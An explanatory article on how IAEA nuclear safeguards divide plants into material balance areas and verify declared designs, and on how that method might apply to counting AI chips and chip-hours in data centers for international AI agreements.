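# Material balance areas, design verification and data centers as accounting units for AI compute

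## What is being counted in a nuclear plant and in a data center?

Nuclear safeguards are the technical measures the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that states keep their promises about nuclear material. Two of the main measures at a declared plant are material accounting and design verification. For accounting, the plant is divided into areas where the contents and flows of material can be measured. For design verification, inspectors compare the building and its equipment with the design the state declared. Proposals for verifying international rules on AI borrow parts of this method, treating AI chips like uranium and data centers like the plants that process it.

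The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970, requires every party without nuclear weapons to conclude a safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The state accepts safeguards on all nuclear material in its peaceful activities, and the IAEA has the right and obligation to ensure that they cover all of it, according to its *Guidance for States Implementing Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols* (2016). In its *Safeguards Glossary* (2022), the IAEA aims for credible rather than absolute assurance. It also aims to deter violations, since a state that expects early detection has less reason to cheat.

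The plant's operator records how much material each area holds, measures what moves in and out, and periodically takes a physical inventory. The state's safeguards authority turns those records into reports and sends them to the IAEA. IAEA inspectors then independently check the records, the reports and the material.

A material balance area (MBA) is a defined area in or around a nuclear facility for which the operator can determine everything that enters, leaves and stays. A key measurement point (KMP) is a place where nuclear material takes a form that someone can measure, as a flow or as a stock. With these in place the account comes down to a subtraction:

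material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − removals) − closing stock

Suppose a storage site starts the year with 200 fuel assemblies, receives 40 and ships 60. It should hold 180. If the count comes to 179, either an assembly is missing or an entry is wrong, and someone has to find out which. The IAEA calls a plant that keeps all its material in discrete, intact pieces an item facility, and there the records and the count should match exactly. Where the material is a powder, gas or solution, every measurement has some error, so the agency expects a small difference and has to judge whether measurement error can explain it. Chips are discrete pieces, so a data center is more like the fuel storage site than a plant that handles powder, gas or solution.

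The subtraction is reliable only if every route across the boundary is monitored. If one door is unwatched, the records of receipts and removals are incomplete, and the books can balance even while material leaves.

A sound boundary is not enough to detect every kind of misuse. In one of the IAEA's examples, an operator puts undeclared uranium targets into a safeguarded reactor, irradiates them and removes them once they contain plutonium, while every declared fuel assembly stays in its recorded place. To catch this, inspectors need to know how the reactor is laid out and where targets could be inserted. The state therefore gives the agency a declared design, also called design information, which covers the facility's purpose, layout, capacity, material flows and accounting procedures. Inspectors check it on site throughout the facility's life.

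### From chip to cloud region

An AI chip is a processor, such as a graphics processing unit (GPU), used to train or run AI systems at large scale. According to the chip designer NVIDIA, two of its Rubin GPUs share a board with one general-purpose processor. Each tray, the closest equivalent of an ordinary server, holds two boards, and a rack holds enough trays for 72 GPUs. This rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, is NVIDIA's current product and is in full production.

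The rack draws about 190 kW in its power-saving setting and 230 kW in its faster one, according to the trade site Hashrate Index. *NVIDIA Rubin vs Blackwell*, a guide from the server vendor 2CRSi, gives the same range, and about 24 kW for a more conventional server with eight GPUs. Both sources are secondary, but their figures agree at roughly 3 kW per chip.

Eight racks make up what NVIDIA calls a SuperPOD, which has 576 GPUs and, on the figures above, draws 1.5 to 1.8 MW. In a single article, NVIDIA treats the rack as the main unit of integration, the SuperPOD as the smallest unit of deployment and the data center as the unit of compute. These terms don't identify one natural unit or settle which of the three an accountant should use.

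Racks stand in a data hall, a room or building section with shared power and cooling. A hall with 10 MW for its computing equipment, to take a round number, could run about forty of these racks, or nearly 3,000 chips. One or more data-center buildings on a single site make a campus, and at this level public figures exist, because a campus is hard to hide from a satellite. The research organization Epoch AI estimates the size of the largest ones from satellite images, permits and knowledge of how companies build them. Its five leaders at the end of November 2026 were these:

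| Site | Owner | IT power (MW) | Computing capacity (H100 equivalents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus | Meta | 676 | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 |

The last column shows how many NVIDIA H100s, an older model, would match the performance of a site's chips, not how many chips the site holds. The choice of measure can change how sites rank. New Carlisle has more megawatts than Abilene but much less computing capacity.

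IT power is the electric power that reaches the computing equipment, excluding cooling and other overheads. Epoch AI's *Methodology* calculates it by multiplying the number of chips by the server power per chip, then by 1.14 to cover the remaining computing equipment. It then multiplies IT power by a further factor, by default 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else, to get the capacity of the whole facility. A Rubin chip in a 230 kW rack accounts for about 3.2 kW of the rack's capacity and, with these factors applied, 4.4 to 5.1 kW of the facility's. These figures are for capacity, and Epoch AI says average consumption is typically 60 to 80% of that.

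These are an outsider's estimates, and nobody has declared anything to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) warns that about 80% of its IT-power figures fall within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. For Colossus 2, a factor of 1.4 either way gives a range of 890 to 1,740 MW. The ranking, dated 6 November, put Colossus 2 second at 946 MW. Within a month that figure had risen by 300 MW, either because of new equipment or because the estimate had improved. Epoch AI estimates that its list covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a plausible range of 30 to 79%.

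The size of the largest data center also changes quickly. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that pace, it more than triples between one annual inventory and the next. Epoch AI projects that Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, the biggest site under construction, will reach about 2,263 MW of IT power in 2028.

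Epoch AI counts buildings as one data center if they stand near each other, usually less than 10 km apart, and share a hardware owner or facility operator. The buildings need not share a network, and Epoch AI does not distinguish single buildings from campuses. This definition is sensible for a research database, but an accounting area would need a much stricter boundary, with every way in and out known.

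The loosest layer is the cloud region, a named group of data centers in one geographic area that a provider sells as one location. A region is more a sales category than a physical site with a boundary. The owner of the hardware may also not be its user. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI as the owner of Colossus 1, the older of the two Colossus sites, and the AI company Anthropic as its user. The public often does not know who rents what share of a site.

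### The networks between the chips

Walls and fences describe where chips are. What the chips can do together depends on the network, and here the layers look different.

Inside the rack, NVIDIA's NVLink connects every GPU to every other through dedicated switches, at 3.6 terabytes per second per GPU, counting both directions. The 72 GPUs appear to software as one large accelerator. Between racks, each GPU has 1.6 terabits per second over Ethernet or a similar network called InfiniBand. With eight bits to a byte, the link inside the rack is about nine times as fast in each direction. For longer distances, NVIDIA offers Spectrum-XGS, a version of its Ethernet system that adjusts congestion control to the distance between sites so that distant data centers can share work.

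A cluster is a set of AI chips on a network fast enough for them to work on one task. It may fill half a hall or a whole campus, or, with enough engineering, stretch over several campuses. One data center can also run many unrelated jobs at once for different users, as Epoch AI notes. An accounting area drawn around a building would therefore include the chips inside it, but not necessarily all of any task they perform, and it might well include parts of several companies' tasks.

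### A stock of chips and a stream of chip-hours

Like nuclear material, chips stay where they are until someone moves them. If a hall starts the quarter with 2,880 chips, receives 288 and sends away 72, it should end with 3,096, and an inspector can count them. Removing chips is not hard. NVIDIA builds its trays without internal cables so that technicians can service them quickly, and chips can therefore leave a rack four at a time during routine repairs.

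Even a stock of chips is not fully comparable to a stock of nuclear material. The IAEA keeps its accounts in units of weight, such as grams of plutonium, and a gram is the same amount every year, but newer chips can do more computation than older ones. NVIDIA rates a Rubin GPU at 35 petaflops for training in its 4-bit number format (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second) and a GPU from the previous generation, Blackwell, at 10. An operator who replaces every Blackwell GPU with a Rubin GPU has the same number of chips but 3.5 times the rated capacity.

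The larger difficulty is that rules on AI would mostly concern what chips do. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND, looks at the use of thousands of AI chips for several months, the scale at which companies develop the most capable models. The natural measure of such use is the chip-hour, which is one AI chip in use for one hour. Two thousand chips running for ninety days use about 4.3 million chip-hours.

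An inspector who arrives on day 91 will find the same 2,000 chips whether they ran the declared job, ran another job or stood idle throughout. Chip-hours are used or lost as they occur, and the operator cannot store them. There is therefore no closing stock to measure, which is the last term of the nuclear equation. The only remaining evidence of how the chips were used is what somebody recorded at the time, such as logs, power readings and copies of network traffic.

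The nearest nuclear parallel to counting chip-hours is tracking the heat a running reactor produces. The operator uses records of that heat over a period to calculate how much plutonium has formed in the fuel. The plutonium stays in the fuel, so someone can measure it later and check the calculation. But chip-hours leave behind at most a trained model, a file that its holder can copy or delete.

The number of chips does limit how much they can be used. Two thousand chips cannot supply more than 4.3 million chip-hours in ninety days, so if the operator declares 3 million, the other 1.3 million are unaccounted for. One of the checks that Baker and colleagues propose uses the same reasoning, requiring the declared uses to add up to the total that sensors such as power meters indicate. Accounting for the chips' use therefore requires counting them, but the count alone is not enough.

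No treaty applies safeguards to compute today. Baker and colleagues divide the verification that such a treaty would require into checking the uses that states declare and ruling out undeclared uses in both known and hidden data centers. They think states could eventually do both, but many of the technologies they describe do not exist yet or have never been tested against a determined adversary. Whether the nuclear method carries over depends on whether anyone can draw a boundary around AI compute where every chip going in or out is detected, and whether inspectors can check what lies inside it, including work that has left no stock to recount.

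## How does the IAEA divide a nuclear plant for accounting?

The IAEA divides a nuclear plant into material balance areas (MBAs). The rules come from its 1972 template for agreements with states, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States Required*, which specialists usually call INFCIRC/153. Under paragraph 110, the operator must be able to determine how much nuclear material is in every transfer into or out of an MBA and, whenever necessary, to determine the MBA's contents by specified procedures.

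A material balance area can span several rooms or even several sites. According to the IAEA glossary, one "catch-all" area can cover many places in a country that each use only a little nuclear material. Each of these places is then often a key measurement point (KMP) within the area.

A key measurement point (KMP) must be a place where the material is in a measurable form. An operator can weigh a cylinder of uranium, but not the uranium dust lining a ventilation duct. Under paragraph 108, KMPs include an area's inputs, outputs, storage places and measured discards, meaning material the operator measures or estimates before disposing of it.

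The position of the boundary determines what the IAEA learns from the state's reports. According to the IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* (2008), a state reports material that crosses the boundary as an inventory change, and material inside it as part of the physical inventory. The state does not report movements within the area, but it does report certain changes that occur there without movement, such as the formation of plutonium from uranium in a reactor.

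Under paragraph 30 of the template, the IAEA reports its conclusions for each of these areas, stating how much material is unaccounted for over a given period and how accurate that figure is.

### Where the boundary goes

Under paragraph 46(b), the IAEA uses the plant's declared design to determine the material balance areas and select the key measurement points. The paragraph lists four criteria, and the words "inter alia" allow others.

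The size of an area should be "related to the accuracy with which the material balance can be established". Errors in weighing and sampling tend to grow with the amount of material, so a loss is usually harder to notice in a larger area. An error of 0.3% amounts to 30 kg a year at a plant that handles 10 tonnes annually, and 3,000 kg at one that handles 1,000 tonnes. The template gives no formula for the right size, so the IAEA has to judge.

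The IAEA should also use containment and surveillance to help make the flow measurements complete. These measures include seals, cameras and physical barriers that show whether anyone has moved material or equipment between inspections. If only two openings in a solid wall are in regular use, the operator can measure material at those two and the IAEA can seal or watch the rest. The IAEA's 2017 guidance for designers of fuel fabrication plants therefore recommends keeping the number of openings that need seals or monitoring to a minimum.

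The template also allows the IAEA to combine areas already in use at a facility, or at several distinct sites, into one for its own accounts if it determines that this is consistent with its verification requirements. An operator can have business reasons for a finer division, such as keeping different customers' uranium apart. According to the IAEA's 2014 guidance for reactor designers, the operator's boundaries and the IAEA's need not be identical, though verification might be simpler if they are.

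Finally, a state may ask for "a special material balance area around a process step involving commercially sensitive information". The template does not explain how such an area would work, but the definition of an MBA gives a fair idea. If a company wants to keep the design of a furnace secret, a boundary around the furnace lets inspectors account for the uranium mainly by measuring what goes in and out, so they need to see less of the equipment. An AI company might want similar protection for part of a data center.

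A state's request does not guarantee this protection, because the template provides only that such an area "may" be established if the state requests it. The area must also meet both conditions in paragraph 110, including the one on physical inventory. If uranium remains in the furnace when the operator takes the inventory, someone has to measure it, estimate it credibly or empty the furnace first.

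### Who decides what

The operator usually has its own accounting areas before the IAEA chooses any. Under paragraph 43(d), the state must describe them to the IAEA as part of the design information, together with the flow measurements and the procedures for taking inventory. The state uses a standard form, the design information questionnaire (DIQ). The IAEA then determines the areas for its own accounts. At a new reactor, it can make a preliminary choice during basic design, before construction starts.

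The IAEA and the state negotiate a facility attachment, a document that fixes the accounting areas, measurement points and inspection arrangements for one facility. The attachment is part of the subsidiary arrangements, the documents that set out how the state's safeguards agreement works in practice. According to the handbook, the IAEA bases the negotiations on model attachments for various types of facility. The attachment lists the key measurement points for flow and inventory, defines typical batches of material, specifies reporting codes and normally sets the timing of the physical inventory.

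Under the template, the IAEA therefore determines the areas, but they are recorded in subsidiary arrangements that the state must also accept. The two sides should make every effort to bring these arrangements into force within 90 days of the safeguards agreement, and can change them later without amending the agreement. Paragraph 47 requires the IAEA to re-examine the design information in light of changes in operating conditions, new safeguards technology or experience with verification. If the two sides disagree about how to apply the agreement and cannot settle it by negotiation, either can generally take the dispute to arbitration.

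These negotiations also determine where inspectors may go. On a routine inspection, paragraph 76(c) limits them to the plant's records and to the "strategic points" named in the subsidiary arrangements. Strategic points include KMPs and places where the IAEA uses containment and surveillance. If the arrangements leave out a storeroom, inspectors have no right to enter it on a routine inspection.

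Until the subsidiary arrangements list the strategic points, inspectors checking a state's initial report may go to any location where that report, or an inspection connected with it, indicates that there is nuclear material. A state therefore does not gain by delaying the list.

Once the plant is running, the state reports each area's inventory changes within 30 days after the end of the month in which they happened, and its material balance within 30 days after the physical inventory.

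### A reactor and a fuel plant

According to the handbook, most facilities have only one material balance area (MBA), which covers the whole facility. A typical example is a light water reactor, the most common type of power reactor. Large plants that process loose material often need more than one MBA. For some fuel fabrication plants, the IAEA uses three: a receiving store, a process area and a product store.

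| | Power reactor (one area) | Fuel fabrication plant (three areas) |
|---|---|---|
| Flow in | Fresh fuel receipts | Feed material (KMP 1); high-grade nuclear material, if any (KMP 5) |
| Flow within the plant | Fresh fuel store to core; core to spent fuel store | Receiving store to process area (KMP 2); process area to product store (KMP 3) |
| Flow out | Spent fuel shipments | Finished fuel (KMP 4); solid waste and analytical samples (KMP 6) |
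| Inventory | Fresh fuel store; core; spent fuel store | Receiving store; process area; product store |

The reactor entries follow the 2014 guidance, which describes a simplified layout with four flow KMPs and three inventory KMPs. The numbered entries for the fuel plant come from the 2017 guidance, which does not number separate inventory KMPs but generally places KMPs in storage areas as well as on transfer paths. Inspectors also check the material in process vessels. Both publications are non-binding advice for designers, and a real facility attachment may differ.

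Accounting at the reactor relies on counting fuel assemblies, which are bundles of rods that stay intact while the plant uses them. Their contents are harder to account for than their number, because the reactor consumes uranium and produces plutonium. According to the 2014 guidance, the new composition is hard to calculate accurately and even harder to measure. If a plant has equipment for replacing individual rods, someone could also remove material from an assembly without changing the count.

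Inspectors cannot always see every fuel assembly. Reactors increasingly run for long periods between refuelings, for example 18 months, so in some calendar years the core stays closed. According to the glossary, inspectors can then check the rest of the inventory and wait to verify the core, which has been under seal since the previous inventory check, until it is next open.

The fuel plant starts and ends with countable objects but handles loose material in between. Uranium may arrive as uranium hexafluoride in cylinders. The plant heats it into a gas, converts it to an oxide powder and presses the powder into pellets. It then bakes and grinds the pellets, loads them into rods and groups the rods into assemblies. The process also leaves scrap, waste and hold-up (material that stays in the equipment). The 2017 guidance calls hold-up "notoriously difficult to control or quantify". The three-area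 layout keeps this uncertainty in the middle area, between two areas of countable objects.

The template's limits on routine inspection reflect this difference. A reactor adds 50 inspector-days to the state's yearly maximum. A large plant that handles low-enriched uranium adds 100, plus an amount that depends on how much material it holds or processes.

### Working one balance

An area's records give its book inventory, the amount that should be there after all receipts and removals. Material unaccounted for (MUF) is the book inventory minus the physical inventory.

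A hypothetical fuel plant begins the year with 50,000 kg of uranium, receives 100,000 kg and ships 98,900 kg. Its book inventory is therefore 51,100 kg. The physical inventory is 51,050 kg, which leaves 50 kg unaccounted for.

Whether 50 kg is a lot depends on how well the plant can measure. The glossary gives an expected uncertainty of 0.3% (relative standard deviation) for closing a balance at a uranium fuel fabrication plant. The IAEA set this value in the 1970s from operating experience and considers it achievable in normal operation. Assuming the percentage applies to throughput, one standard deviation is about 300 kg, six times the 50 kg.

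If the errors follow a normal distribution, the plant's MUF will fall between minus 600 and plus 600 kg in about 95% of years when nothing is missing. A negative MUF means that the measured inventory contained more uranium than the books show. A result of 50 kg is therefore no cause for alarm, but it doesn't prove that nothing was removed. If somebody removed 300 kg during the year, the MUF would exceed 600 kg only about 16% of the time. If they removed 600 kg, it would do so only half the time.

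According to the handbook, a nonzero MUF does not by itself indicate that anyone has diverted material, but it estimates how much might have been available for diversion. The 2017 guidance warns that an operator could abuse this by inflating the reported MUF or exaggerating the measurement uncertainty. The IAEA therefore has to verify the claimed uncertainty as well as the quantities. It can compare its own analyses of samples with the operator's, or have the operator measure standards whose values the IAEA already knows.

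### What three areas gain and cost

Now divide the same plant into three areas. The figures are again invented, and for simplicity they leave out waste and samples.

| Uranium (kg) | Receiving store | Process area | Product store | Whole plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 30,000 | 5,000 | 15,000 | 50,000 |
| Receipts | 100,000 | 99,500 | 99,400 | 100,000 |
| Shipments | 99,500 | 99,400 | 98,900 | 98,900 |
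| Book inventory | 30,500 | 5,100 | 15,500 | 51,100 |
| Closing stock | 30,500 | 5,050 | 15,500 | 51,050 |
| Unaccounted for | 0 | 50 | 0 | 50 |

The total discrepancy is still 50 kg, but it can now be traced to the process area, where measurement error is a plausible explanation. Measurement error would not plausibly explain a discrepancy in either of the two stores. If a finished assembly containing 450 kg of uranium disappeared, the loss would be one and a half standard deviations in a balance for the whole plant, which could pass as measurement error. In the product store, the count would be one assembly short, and someone would have to explain the shortage.

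The division also separates the plant's losses from disagreements with suppliers over weight. A receiving plant first records a delivery at the weight the supplier stated. If its own measurements show 40 kg less, it reports the 40 kg as a shipper/receiver difference and adjusts its books. In this example, that would account for 40 of the 50 kg and leave an MUF of 10 kg. A separate receiving store lets the plant find the difference before the uranium enters the process.

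Dividing the plant does not make the process area's account much more precise, though. Almost all the uranium still passes through it, so 0.3% of its throughput is still about 300 kg. If the plant drew up balances monthly instead, each would cover a throughput of about 8,300 kg, and 0.3% of that is 25 kg. The total uncertainty would be larger, because the operator would also have to determine the stock in the process area every month. That stock is about 5,000 kg, so a 1% error in it would be 50 kg.

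The extra areas also add work. The internal transfers at KMPs 2 and 3, nearly 200,000 kg a year, now cross MBA boundaries, so the operator has to measure and record them and the state has to report them. Each area needs its own records, physical inventory and balance.

New boundaries also create new places for errors. If the scale at KMP 2 reads a total of 100 kg too high over the year, the receiving store appears to have gained 100 kg and the process area's MUF rises to 150 kg. The two errors cancel out in the plant's total. An inspector who checked only one area would be misled, so it helps to check the balances together.

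Under the 2017 guidance, a plant can use a single MBA instead of three if it has enough KMPs to identify shipper/receiver differences and the plant's MUF separately. Inspectors would still get much of the same detail from the plant's records, but the state would not have to report each internal transfer, and the IAEA would give one conclusion for the whole plant.

### How accurate meters can miss a loss

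A meter measures only what passes it, so if the boundary is in the wrong place, the account can miss a loss even when every reading is correct.

One danger is a gap between two areas. Suppose the fuel plant weighs its pellets just before grinding them and records 99,400 kg leaving the process area. The product store, whose boundary begins after the grinder, records receiving the same amount without weighing the pellets again. The IAEA's reporting system permits this and has codes for data that rely on a measurement made in another area.

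Grinding turns 100 kg of the uranium into dust. The process area's books no longer include that dust, but it never reaches the product store. Someone could take it without changing either balance, because both areas use the same figure for the transfer. Weighing the pellets after grinding instead of before would keep the dust in the process area's account until the operator measured it. Weighing the pellets again on arrival would also reveal the gap, because the total would be 100 kg less than the process area's figure.

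An area that is too large can also hide a loss. Suppose one area contains two storerooms and a 100 kg drum is missing from the first. The operator counts the second storeroom on Monday, moves a drum from there to the first overnight and counts the first on Tuesday. The same drum appears in both counts, so the closing stock looks complete. The state has no transfer to report because both rooms are in the same area. If the rooms were separate areas, the transfer should appear in both areas' accounts, and the operator would have to falsify a record to leave it out.

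Even that would not stop an operator from borrowing material from another facility for the day of the count. The 2017 guidance lists this as a method of concealment and recommends simultaneous or random inspections to counter it. Unique identifiers on the drums would also help.

An unmeasured route can also carry material in both directions. If 500 kg of undeclared uranium enters the fuel plant through a side door and leaves by the same door as finished fuel, the recorded receipts and shipments are both 500 kg too low. The two omissions cancel out, so the MUF is still 50 kg. No declared uranium is missing, but the plant has processed uranium without the IAEA's knowledge. To detect this, inspectors can compare the plant's receipts with its suppliers' shipments and examine the plant's operating records. Comparing receipts with shipments won't reveal the transfer if the supplier is also hiding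 it.

The reactor guidance therefore suggests looking for unmonitored opportunities for diversion or misuse during basic design, when the designers can still move a wall or a measuring point. New opportunities can appear later, and the template addresses these separately from the material balance. If the containment changes unexpectedly and makes unauthorized removal possible, the state must send the IAEA a special report without delay, whether or not any material is missing.

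## How does the IAEA check a plant against its declared design?

The IAEA looks for undeclared doors, pipes and storerooms by studying the design documents the state submits (design information examination) and by sending inspectors to compare those documents with the actual plant (design information verification, or DIV). Inspectors repeat DIV throughout the plant's life, until it can no longer handle nuclear material.

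Inspectors visit more of the plant during design information verification (DIV) than during a routine inspection, which is limited to agreed strategic points. According to the IAEA's *Safeguards Implementation Practices Guide on Facilitating IAEA Verification Activities* (2014), inspectors often need to enter areas that hold no nuclear material, such as control rooms, and areas normally closed during operation because of radiation. The IAEA can't always tell the state in advance exactly where they will need to go.

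### When the state must declare a plant

Suppose a state decides in March 2027 to build a power reactor. Construction starts on 1 January 2030, and the first fuel arrives on 1 January 2036.

Paragraph 42 of the IAEA's 1972 template requires the state to submit design information "as early as possible" before nuclear material enters a new plant. Code 3.1 of the subsidiary arrangements sets the exact deadline. In the 1976 version, this was "normally no later than 180 days" before the plant was due to receive nuclear material, as quoted by the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank (2009). Under that version, the state in this example could wait until July 2035, five and a half years after construction began.

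The original deadline gave the IAEA too little time to plan and prepare safeguards, so its governing board changed the rule in 1992. Under modified Code 3.1, the state must submit preliminary design information as soon as it decides to build the plant or authorize its construction, whichever comes first. The IAEA's *Safeguards Implementation Practices Guide on Provision of Information to the IAEA* (2016) adds two later deadlines, the last of which matches the original.

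| Date | Event | Due under the original rule | Due under the modified rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2027 | Decision to build | Nothing | Preliminary design information |
| 5 July 2029 | 180 days before construction | Nothing | First full questionnaire |
| 5 July 2035 | 180 days before first fuel | Design information | Questionnaire with drawings of the plant as built |

The first submission can contain little detail. In one state that the 2016 guide describes, it usually contains the operator's name, the type of reactor, the general location and a tentative schedule. The IAEA still gets nearly nine years' notice in this example, instead of six months.

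The extra time matters most for the parts of a plant that construction hides. An inspector who first arrives in July 2035 can measure a finished room but can't see a pipe inside its concrete wall. If inspectors know the schedule, they can photograph the moulds before the builders pour the concrete. The IAEA can also ask for cable ducts and camera positions while they are still cheap to add.

States usually accept the modified rule through an exchange of letters, without a vote in their legislatures. Iran later tried to return to the original version, which led to a long dispute. The IAEA's *Statement by the Legal Adviser* (2009) explains that Code 3.1 governs when a state submits its design information and does not restrict when inspectors may verify it. The right to verify is continuous and applies at any stage of construction, even if the site holds no nuclear material.

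### What the operator has to answer

The operator supplies most of the answers for the design information questionnaire (DIQ), which differs for each type of plant. The United Kingdom's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) publishes its versions. Its *Research and Power Reactors Design Information Questionnaire* (2026) has 59 questions, and each page is marked "highly confidential".

The first twelve items ask for general information. The operator gives the plant's owner, purpose, status and construction dates, and attaches maps and drawings that show fences, entrances, storage areas and the routes nuclear material will take. The next groups of items cover the reactor, its fuel and how fuel moves through the plant.

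Some of the answers most useful for detecting misuse describe the reactor's interior. The operator must supply a diagram of the reactor vessel with all its openings (question 43), the number and size of the channels for fuel and control elements (question 45), and the average neutron flux in the core (question 46). These answers help the IAEA work out where someone could irradiate undeclared uranium targets, since that takes space, a way in and out, and enough neutrons.

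Other questions are about accounting. For every measurement point, the operator fills in a block of 15 items, including the measuring equipment, its accuracy and its calibration frequency. ONR's *Reprocessing Facilities Design Information Questionnaire* (2026), for plants that dissolve spent fuel and separate out the plutonium, has 19 items in this block. The operator of such a plant must also state its design capacity in tonnes per year, estimate how much material will stay in the equipment and explain how staff make sure a vessel is empty.

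At the end of both forms, the operator gives the planned dates for closing the plant and explains how it will recover the nuclear material and remove or disable the essential equipment.

### How the IAEA examines the answers

The IAEA first checks whether the declared design documents contain everything it needs to design safeguards for the plant, and asks for clarification if they don't. It also uses these documents to plan what inspectors will check on site.

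The IAEA can also check the operator's answers against each other. Suppose the operator declares a reactor with a thermal output of 3,000 MW that runs at 90% of capacity. It produces about 985,500 megawatt-days of heat a year. If each tonne of fuel yields 50,000 megawatt-days before the operator removes it, the reactor needs about 20 tonnes of new fuel a year. An operator who declares a need for 30 tonnes has either made a mistake or plans to remove fuel much earlier than stated.

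Complex plants take much more work to verify. In one case in the 2014 guide, a state was building a large plant to process loose nuclear material. IAEA experts used the operator's documents to draw their own engineering and process diagrams, detailed enough to follow the material. They then met the operator's engineers and could ask for specialists, such as the engineer responsible for blending. Verifying a plant of this kind can take several years.

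### From the first concrete to full operation

During construction, inspectors have to fit their visits around the builders' schedule, because each area is open for only a limited time. The state can help by agreeing on hold points, which are milestones where its own safeguards authority and the IAEA carry out a full review. At one spent fuel store, a main aim during construction was to ensure nobody could remove fuel through the concrete structure.

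Once the walls are up, inspectors walk through the building with detailed plans. They confirm that the rooms match the drawings and look for features that the drawings don't show. They also assess the capacity of tanks, containers and pipe connections, since larger vessels could let the plant process more material than declared.

Commissioning comes next, when the operator tests the finished systems against their specifications, sometimes with nuclear material. The IAEA tests its own equipment at the same time. The operator should add its calibration and test results to the DIQ, so the IAEA can compare the instruments' actual performance with the accuracy it was told to expect.

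After a plant starts operating, inspectors typically carry out design information verification (DIV) once a year, often along with the physical inventory check. They read values in the control room, review operating records and ask about anything unusual, such as a transport flask in an unexpected place. During maintenance shutdowns, they may also see areas that are normally closed.

How often the IAEA checks a plant's design depends on how quickly the plant changes. A geological repository, where the operator buries spent fuel in tunnels, needs frequent checks because its shape keeps changing. Across all plants, the IAEA carried out 676 design information verifications (DIVs) and 2,262 inspections between July 2021 and June 2022, according to the website Hiroshima for Peace, citing a report by the agency's Director General.

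An operator could alter a plant and change it back within a year, so the IAEA also relies on the state to report changes. The facility attachment specifies which changes the state must report in advance. According to the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, information on significant changes to US plants under these arrangements is due within 45 days of the decision to modify the plant. If a dishonest operator hides a change, the IAEA has to find it without the state's report.

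### Rebuilding a plant that still holds fuel

Modifying a plant can be harder to verify than building it, because inspectors have to keep track of the nuclear material while the building around it changes. The 2014 guide describes an operator that added new ponds to a spent fuel store while the existing ponds were still in use. The state sent the IAEA drawings, a schedule and the expected new capacity before the work began. The agency's staff were concerned about how to keep the existing seals and cameras effective and how to verify that the builders made no new openings through which fuel could be removed.

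Before the work started, inspectors confirmed that one pond was empty. The operator covered it and put up a temporary wall between the old building and the construction site. While the wall was going up, the IAEA used its cameras to confirm that no nuclear material entered or left.

Later, a crane near the temporary wall blocked the surveillance system's view while workers replaced the ventilation pipes. Inspectors instead compared the store's dimensions with the declared design to check that the routes for moving fuel hadn't changed. This was a weaker check than continuous video because it could show whether the routes were the same at the time of the inspection, but not what had moved in the meantime.

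When the new ponds were ready, the operator removed the temporary wall. Inspectors walked through the enlarged building, found no new openings and reassessed the cameras. The cameras were fitted with wider lenses to cover the larger space.

### When a plant stops counting as a plant

DIV continues after an operator shuts down a reactor. If the fuel is still there, the operator could restart the plant, so inspections continue too. DIV continues even after the operator has removed the fuel, because the equipment could still work. It also applies to a plant that the operator completed but never used.

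To decide when to stop, the IAEA uses an essential equipment list. Its staff draw up this list for each plant while they examine the design, and it names the equipment, systems and structures the plant needs in order to operate. They consider whether an item:

- is essential to the main process;
- is easy to buy;
- is difficult to modify, reinstall or repair;
- would attract attention if someone modified, reinstalled or repaired it;
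- is especially important for safeguards;
- was specially designed for nuclear work.

The list can also include items that only support the main process, such as racks for fresh fuel, the spent fuel pond and transport containers. The state should tell the IAEA before anyone changes a listed item.

At the end of the plant's life, the operator must remove all the nuclear material and remove or disable every item on the list. Inspectors must verify this before the IAEA considers the plant decommissioned for safeguards purposes and ends DIV, which can happen while the building is still standing.

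Someone could later bring equipment back to the plant. Some states have an additional protocol, an agreement that gives the IAEA more information and wider access. In those states, inspectors can return to confirm that the plant is still out of use.

### What the instruments can show

The basic method is to compare the building with its drawings. Inspectors carry floor plans and measure rooms, sometimes with a laser range finder. They may also take photographs to compare on later visits. Commercially sensitive photographs or drawings can stay at the plant under an IAEA seal, so the agency can consult them again without taking copies away.

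Three-dimensional laser scanning automates part of this comparison. A scanner measures the distance to many points on the surrounding surfaces, and software combines the measurements into a model. Inspectors can rescan the same place later and look for differences. This is especially useful for dense pipework, where a person could easily miss an added branch.

Inspectors have used laser scanning at Onkalo, the Finnish disposal facility for spent fuel, since 2014. *A Decade of 3D Laser Scanning for Design Information Verification* describes how high-precision scanners on fixed stands record each tunnel section after excavation, adding to a 3D model as construction continues. For later checks, inspectors use a mobile scanner and compare its results with the model.

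The smallest change such a system can detect depends on the equipment and the scene. The summary of *3D Laser-Based Scene Change Detection for Basic Technical Characteristics / Design Information Verification* (2010), a technical sheet on an earlier system, mentions "minute changes" without giving a figure in millimetres.

Suppose the fixed scanner locates a point on a wall with a standard deviation of 2 mm and the mobile one with 20 mm. If the errors are independent, the difference between the two scans has a standard deviation of √(2² + 20²), or about 20 mm, nearly all of it from the mobile scanner. A change of less than 40 mm at that point would be hard to distinguish from error, however good the original model was. Averaging over many points would help, but it wouldn't correct a poor alignment of the two scans. This limit may be acceptable in a tunnel, since any route for removing spent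 fuel would have to be much wider than 40 mm, but it might not be in a room full of thin pipes.

Scanning also records only surfaces the laser can reach. It can't reveal a pipe that was already inside a wall at the first scan, so inspectors still need to visit early.

Seals and cameras cover the time between visits. Inspectors can seal a room that will soon become too radioactive to enter, and an intact seal later indicates that nobody has opened it. Because a room can match its drawings and still have an undeclared use, inspectors also wipe surfaces and send the samples for analysis. Traces of nuclear material can show what kind of work has taken place. At one research reactor, inspectors took such samples inside hot cells, which are shielded rooms for handling highly radioactive material.

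### Reactors that arrive already closed

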